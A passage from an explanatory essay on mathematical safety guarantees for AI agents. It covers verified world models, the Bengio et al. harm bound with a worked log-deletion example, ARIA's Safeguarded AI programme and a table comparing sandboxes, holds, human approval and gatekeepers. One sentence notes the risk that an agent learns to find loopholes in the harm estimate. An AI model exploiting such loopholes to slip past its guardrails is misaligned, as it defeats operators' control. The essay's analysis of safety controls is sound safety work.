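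Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would have to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, good world models are possible too. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people inspect them.

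The reply about dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because an agent has to predict only the events that its plan depends on, while a verifier has to predict every effect that the specification covers, including side effects that don't matter to the agent. For example, an agent can sell tables at £45 without knowing which café will cancel an order elsewhere, but a model meant to rule out such losses has to account for that cancellation.

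The point about assumptions is right, but some safety methods need far weaker assumptions. For example, a ban on deleting the customer database requires no model of the customers. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions people might take and proving safety for all of them. Designers then have to decide how broad to make that set, as they do for a safety filter.

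They also expect AI to help with the work, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn world models that a program can also check formally, and cites methods that measure how much a simplified model differs from the original. Engineers could base their choice of ε on such a measurement, at least in the environments where they took it.

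### A bound that listens to the most worried plausible theory

If nobody knows which world model is right, a system can consult many. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' predictions can be badly wrong if the correct member is in the minority. But the highest prediction of harm can't be lower than the correct member's, so it is a safe upper limit on the risk.

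In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the system gives each one a weight. The weight starts at a prior value and rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The system then ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if any theory it kept predicts too much harm.

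Suppose an agent wants to delete some old log files, and there are three theories about what will happen:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 70% | 0.1% |
| A developer may need them | 25% | 2% |
| An auditor will ask for them | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is 3.6%. With α = 0.1, the system drops the auditor theory, because its 5% weight is less than a tenth of the total, and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.04, the system keeps the theory, and the bound rises to 60%.

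Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true chance of harm for any action. If the three theories started with equal weights, α = 0.1 gives a δ of just over 30%, which is a poor guarantee. With a million equally weighted theories, a δ of 5% requires α to be below 0.00000005, so the system has to heed predictions of harm from some very implausible theories.

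In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds. It tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple average. The proof is sound, but in this test the guardrail didn't give a clearly better trade-off between safety and reward.

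The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those considered. The experimenters used a game with ten yes-or-no unknowns, so they could list all 1,024 possibilities. For a business, the danger may come from something that no listed theory includes. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the amount of computation required and the risk that an agent learns to find loopholes in the estimate. The experiment also assumed that stopping is safe, since the game ended when their guardrail rejected every option.

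### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest attempt to build such tools is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director and is now an adviser. The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

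The programme's current director, Ammann, has since narrowed the plan. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general tools for modelling and proof. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), it did so because many of the capabilities those models were meant to provide would probably soon arrive anyway.

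ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and is funding eight cybersecurity projects instead, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Cybersecurity suits proofs better than most fields because engineers can often state exactly what a program must never do. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

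The programme still plans to use backup controllers. For some physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and engineers would certify how the three behave together. The programme is due to end in 2027, and its present focus offers little help with an agent that negotiates or writes to customers.

### Which approach supplies which condition?

The approaches cover different gaps, so an operator could combine them. The shop could let its agent prepare payments in a sandbox, hold them for an hour, and have ARGUS recheck the authorisation before the bank releases the money.

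| Approach | Definition of failure | Safe state to return to | Prediction of effects | Time to act | Control of every effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and limited permissions | Not supplied | A clean copy, until the work is released | Easier, because less can happen | Until the work is released | Supplied, unless the sandbox leaks |
| Delayed commitment | Not supplied | The state before the action, until release | Not supplied | The length of the hold | Only for held actions |
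| Approval by a person or panel | The reviewer's judgement | Only if waiting is safe | The reviewer's judgement | Until the reviewer answers | Only for actions sent for approval |
| ARGUS | Assumed, in the contract | Not supplied | Limited to trial runs on copies | A check just before each effect | Assumed |
| World model with a bound on harm | Assumed or learned | Not supplied | Supplied, if the model or set of theories is adequate | A check before each action | Assumed |
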